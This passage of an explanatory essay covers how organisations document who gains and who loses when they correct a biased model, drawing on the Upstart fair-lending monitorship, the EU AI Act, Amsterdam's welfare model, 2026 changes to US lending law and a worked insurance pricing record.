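7. what the organisation will do about past losses
8. the result that would make it reconsider

An engineer can fill in the error, the cause and the methods, but naming the payer requires someone with authority over prices or budgets. The organisation therefore has to consult that person before it can complete the record.

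### What existing documents leave out

Many developers publish a model card, a short document that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. It covers a model's intended use, its data, and its performance for each group and for combinations of groups. A card for the insurance firm's old model would show that it overestimated B's costs by 40 and underestimated A's by 10, while a card for the new model would show no error in either group. Neither would show that A's members now pay 10 more, because a card describes one version of a model and the cost of a correction is a difference between two.

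The European Union's AI Act demands more of systems it classes as high-risk, including models that assess creditworthiness, decide who gets public benefits, or price life and health insurance, but not car insurance. Their developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and correct them. They must also write technical documentation, which under the European Commission's *Annex 4* must cover "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to meet the Act's requirements. A developer who gives up some accuracy to reduce bias would have to document that. But a sentence such as "we accepted 1% more error to narrow the gap between groups" would probably be enough, even if it didn't mention the people whose premiums rise.

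Public bodies and some private users of these systems, including lenders and life insurers, must also assess in advance which groups a system could harm. This assessment comes closest to a table of losses, but it covers the risks of using the system, not the losses from correcting it.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, benefits and insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendments don't change the wording on trade-offs, but they let small and mid-sized firms supply the documentation on a simplified form. Regulators can read the documentation, as can equality bodies that need it for their work, but customers have no general right to see it.

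A high-risk system already on the market before the deadline comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A large correction could count as a significant change, which gives the owner of an old model a reason not to correct it.

Amsterdam described its welfare fraud model to the public in the Algorithm Register. The entry lists the data the model used and describes how one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. The city writes that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on "almost all sensitive characteristics". The city gives no figures and doesn't name the exceptions, although people in those groups were the most likely to lose from the change.

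The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after abandoning the model. The entry is marked "out of use", but in its text the city still promises a decision once the pilot is complete and still presents the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. The entry leaves out the pilot's results, so a resident who relied on the register would not learn that the model's bias had reversed, or why the city gave up on it.

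### The search for a fairer lending model at Upstart

Few companies have let outsiders publish as much about a possible correction as Upstart, a US lending platform. Its model approves and prices consumer loans that banks and investors fund, using some unusual data, including applicants' education. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this but agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to independent monitoring. The agreement required the monitor to look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness" (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

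The law firm Relman Colfax, which led the monitoring team, reported in 2021 that Black applicants' approval rate was low enough to require a search for alternatives. Its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes that search.

1. The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 36% of Black applicants and 45% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.80. A statistically significant ratio below 0.90 triggered a search.
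2. The monitor trained many versions of the model, with different combinations of the existing variables and different training settings, and measured the error and the approval ratios of each.
3. It ruled out versions that were meaningfully less accurate, created a significant new gap for another protected group, or made an existing one worse.

Two candidates stood out. The error is in points on Upstart's own measure, whose definition is secret.

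| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Relman Colfax is unusually clear about who would pay. Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so its direct income would rise under either model, while the banks and investors would lose profit. Upstart would also lose if they were unhappy enough to withdraw their money.

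The profit figures probably exaggerate the loss, because they are calculated as if the existing model's predictions were correct. If that model wrongly rates someone as a bad risk, a loan to them counts as a bad loan even though they would repay it. The monitor showed that the existing model did overpredict defaults.

The monitor also checked whether the extra loans would go to people who couldn't repay them. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying future defaulters. Model 4 would refuse fewer people who would repay, but lend to more who wouldn't. Some of its cost would therefore fall on borrowers who took on debt they couldn't manage, including borrowers in the group the change was meant to help.

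The published figures don't include the number of applicants whom the existing model would approve and the new one would refuse. For every 1,000 loans now accepted, a rise of 3.7% could mean that the new model accepts 37 others and refuses none of the 1,000, or that it accepts 87 others and refuses 50.

### Why the parties disagreed about accuracy

Upstart and the monitor agreed that an alternative model shouldn't be meaningfully less accurate, but they didn't define how much accuracy it could lose. The monitor set the limit using the uncertainty in the existing model's results. When Upstart tested that model on several portions of its loan data, the average error had a standard error of 10 points, so a fresh test would have about a two-thirds chance of landing within 10 points of that average. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so it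 could accept an alternative whose average error was up to 10 points higher. Model 2 was within this limit, but Model 4 exceeded it.

Upstart instead compared the two models directly on the same portions of data and wanted an alternative to be at least as accurate as the existing model. The two methods can reach opposite conclusions, as a simplified example shows.

| Error on each portion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
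|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| Alternative | 85 | 95 | 105 | 115 | 125 | 105 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7, so the alternative passes the monitor's test. But the alternative is 5 points worse on every portion, so by Upstart's comparison it is clearly less accurate. The results vary across portions because some contain loans that are harder to predict, which affects both models equally.

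Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether a model is less accurate, but it can't show whether a difference of 5 points matters to anyone, which was the monitor's real concern. The monitor's tolerance doesn't measure that either, because it depends on how many tests the lender runs. By the monitor's calculation, a standard error based on 15 portions instead of five would be closer to 5 points than 10. A lender that tested more thoroughly would then have to tolerate only a smaller difference, although each point would cost its investors as much as before.

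The monitor had some direct evidence that small differences may not last. One alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the period used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. It beat the baseline on two of the five portions of those later loans. The result is only suggestive, because the test used a simpler model than Upstart's and the monitor had chosen its variables using data that included the later loans.

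Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, and neither alternative went into use. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that Upstart adopted most of the recommended procedures but never accepted the tolerance, arguing that its investors were especially sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it has to match the existing model exactly, since developers have already tuned that model to do well on the chosen measure. An elaborate search could then become "window-dressing". Upstart maintained that its stricter rule could still narrow gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

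Upstart also proposed a different remedy, a special programme of cheaper loans for disadvantaged groups, which it would identify partly by neighbourhood. Each bank would have decided whether to take part, so only the banks that volunteered would have borne the cost. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the programme. In their joint announcement, Protect Borrowers' *LDF SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024), the parties acknowledged that they still disagreed about the alternative model.

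### US lending law since July 2026

The monitor worked on the assumption that lenders could be liable for disparate impact, when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it. Under the long-standing federal rules, such a practice could be illegal if the lender could meet its business needs about as well in a less harmful way.

In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The consumer group NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* traces the change to an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact rules. Under the new regulation, lenders can't be penalised for unintentional discrimination by a credit model, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new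 rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. The law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* says the regulation also restricts special credit programmes that select customers by race or sex. That would make it harder for a lender to follow Upstart's proposal.

The revised regulation took effect on 21 July 2026, but it doesn't cover every loan. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes the CFPB's view that the revision doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, or state laws on disparate impact. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. A mortgage lender in New Jersey may therefore still have to look for alternatives even if a company making personal loans in another state doesn't.

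Courts may change this again. In May two fair-housing groups and two compliance firms sued to overturn the new regulation. One of the firms, BLDS, had belonged to the Upstart monitoring team. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the regulation in the meantime, that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, and that the case will probably reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

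The Mortgage Bankers Association is also suing to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders to take race into account in ways that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026).

### Setting error costs and tolerances in advance

Upstart and the monitor might have found it easier to agree on a tolerance before they knew which models would pass. The same is true of the costs assigned to different mistakes. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose that an agency put explicit costs on missed cases and false alarms, then choose the model with the lowest total cost among those that keep the groups' rates of missed cases close together. They mention 5 percent as a possible tolerance. For each group, the cost is:

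group's share of the population × (cost of a missed case × rate of missed cases + cost of a false alarm × false positive rate)

Adding this up over all groups gives the total. Wu and colleagues suggest that in cancer screening a missed case could be more than ten times as bad as a false alarm.

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two corrections for 1,000 patients. The first misses 20 cancers and causes 100 false alarms, and the second misses 14 and causes 170. If a missed cancer counts as ten false alarms, the totals are 300 and 310, so the clinic picks the first, which misses more cancers. If it counts as 15, the totals are 400 and 380, and the clinic picks the second. Both weights are defensible, so a manager who already knew the results and wanted to save money on scans could choose ten.

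The clinic can avoid this by settling the figure first, with patients taking part, and dating the document. If people can't agree on one figure, they can agree on a range. Any figure from 5 to 10 would favour the first correction, and any figure from 13 to 20 would favour the second. The clinic would need to resolve the disagreement only if the range included the break-even figure, about 11.7.

As well as limiting the gap between groups, the organisation should set the largest loss it will accept for any single group, because a developer could close the gap by making the model worse for the groups it serves best. It should also set the largest overall loss it will accept in money or accuracy. The losses it already tolerates are a reasonable guide. Relman Colfax found that some lenders keep using a model until a standard measure of accuracy has fallen by 5%, and argues that such a lender can't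 plausibly reject a fairer alternative over a drop of the same size.

The tolerance also has to be wide enough to test. If a group includes 400 people with cancer and the model misses 20% of them, chance alone typically moves that rate by 2 percentage points. With a limit of 1 point, the result would depend mostly on chance. The organisation can collect more data or accept a wider limit, but it should decide that before the test too.

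### Checking each group after release

A model that meets its tolerances in a test can still fail in use, as Amsterdam's did. So the organisation needs to repeat the comparison for each group after release, using the same measures and limits.

This is slow for small groups. Suppose the insurance firm's claims have a standard deviation of 150 per customer per year, since most people claim nothing and a few claim a lot. The average yearly cost of B's 200 members has a standard error of 150 ÷ √200, or about 10.6. In a typical year, the observed average would be within about 21 of the true one. The firm would probably notice an overcharge of 40 after a year, but not one of 10. With three years of claims, the margin narrows to 12 for B and to 6 for A's 800 members.

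Checking many groups causes the opposite problem. A firm that tests 20 groups every quarter, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm per test, should expect about one false alarm each quarter. It makes sense to investigate each alarm but change prices only if the difference persists or the firm finds a cause.

Some errors never appear in the data, such as those about applicants a lender turned away. Relman Colfax points to a similar problem with advertising. A lender that advertises mainly to people it expects to approve may attract few applicants from a disadvantaged group, and most of those few may be approved. The approval ratio then improves even though the group gets fewer loans. So a lender should track the number of applications from each group as well as the approval rate. An insurer should also count the customers who leave, since a price rise may drive out the people whose losses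 the insurer meant to monitor.

### Lawsuits and data that may be illegal to hold

Lawyers have good reason to be nervous about a candid record. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff has to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed, and a list of rejected corrections could provide much of the evidence. Relman Colfax suspects that many companies would refuse to share the kind of information Upstart shared.

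The recent change in federal law reduces this danger for some US lenders, but intentional discrimination is still illegal. A note that a lender altered its model to help a racial group could now be the more damaging document, because applicants who lost out might use it against the lender. Figures showing that the model overestimated that group's defaults would probably be much easier to defend. This is one more reason to record whether a change corrects an error or departs from an accurate prediction.

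However, a firm that keeps no record is also at risk, because its emails and test results still exist and it has less evidence that it acted in good faith. Good faith helped the Los Angeles pension plan avoid paying refunds. The risk of a lawsuit is a better argument for limiting who can read the full record than for not writing one. Relman Colfax wrote a confidential version of its 2022 report for the parties and a public version without commercial secrets. A firm could do the same, provided the public version includes how many people in each group gain and lose, and who pays. That information reveals little about how a model works. Public agencies have a weaker case for secrecy because they have no competitors.

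The objection about group data is harder to answer, because a table of gains and losses by race requires some information about race. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages, so analysts estimate it, often from surnames and addresses. The Upstart monitor used such estimates but left out Native American and multiracial applicants because it considered the estimates for them too unreliable. A law that protects applicants' data can therefore also prevent an error affecting a small group from being found and corrected.

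European law now offers a partial solution. Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has let developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. National Law Review reports that the EU's two data protection bodies had asked for this strict limit in January. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't be enough. It must also secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected, if not sooner.

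These conditions make long-term monitoring harder. If a developer deletes the data on ethnic origin after the correction, it can't repeat the test a year later without collecting the data again. An outside auditor can't have the individual data. But the developer can keep totals, such as the number of people in each group who gained and who lost, as long as the groups are large enough that no one can be identified. The developer should therefore complete the table of gains and losses before deleting the data. Sex and age aren't on the law's list of sensitive data, so Article 4a doesn't restrict their use, although ordinary privacy law still applies.

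### A completed record for the price example

The record below assumes that the law allows the firm to charge by group and that its customers will accept a gradual change. The firm overcharged B in years 1 to 3 and decides on new prices at the end of year 3. The cause, the committee and the objections are invented.

Since one year of claims would have been enough to reveal the overcharge, the firm refunds years 2 and 3 but not year 1.

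| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | B pays 100 from year 4. A pays 105 in year 4 and 110 from year 5. |
| Error and evidence | A paid 100 and cost 110 (likely range 104 to 116, from 2,400 customer-years). B paid 140 and cost 100 (88 to 112, from 600 customer-years). |
| Cause | The original data included only 60 customers from B, and a few large claims pushed their average up to 140. The firm then set A's price at 100 so that total premiums would match expected claims of 108,000. |
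| Options rejected | Charging A 110 at once: too little notice. A single price of 108: B would still overpay by 8, and a rival could take its members. Keeping A at 100: the firm would lose 8,000 every year. |
| Gains and losses in year 4 | 800 people in A pay 5 more each. 200 people in B pay 40 less each. The firm loses 4,000. |
| Gains and losses from year 5 | 800 people in A pay 10 more each than before the correction. 200 people in B pay 40 less each. The firm breaks even. |
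| Who pays, and why | A pays in the long run, because each group should cover its own cost. The firm pays 4,000 in year 4, because A's members made plans around a price it offered them. |
| The past | The firm refunds B's members 40 for each of years 2 and 3, including people who have left. This costs 16,000, which comes from profits on other products and not from later premiums. It refunds nothing for year 1. |
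| Who decided | The pricing committee, by five votes to two, after hearing three customers from each group. |
| Who objected | A customer from A: members shouldn't pay for the firm's mistake. Reply: 110 is the cost of their own cover. A customer from B and two committee members: the firm should refund year 1 as well. Reply: it couldn't have known before it had a year of claims. |
| Limits set before the analysis | In the long run, no group pays more than its estimated cost. No one's price rises by more than 5 in a year. The firm spends at most 25,000 on the transition and refunds. |
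| What would reopen the decision | Over any three years, A's average cost is more than 6 away from 110, or B's is more than 12 away from 100. More than 80 members of A leave in a year. The law on pricing by group changes. |
| Next review | End of year 4, by someone who didn't build the model. |
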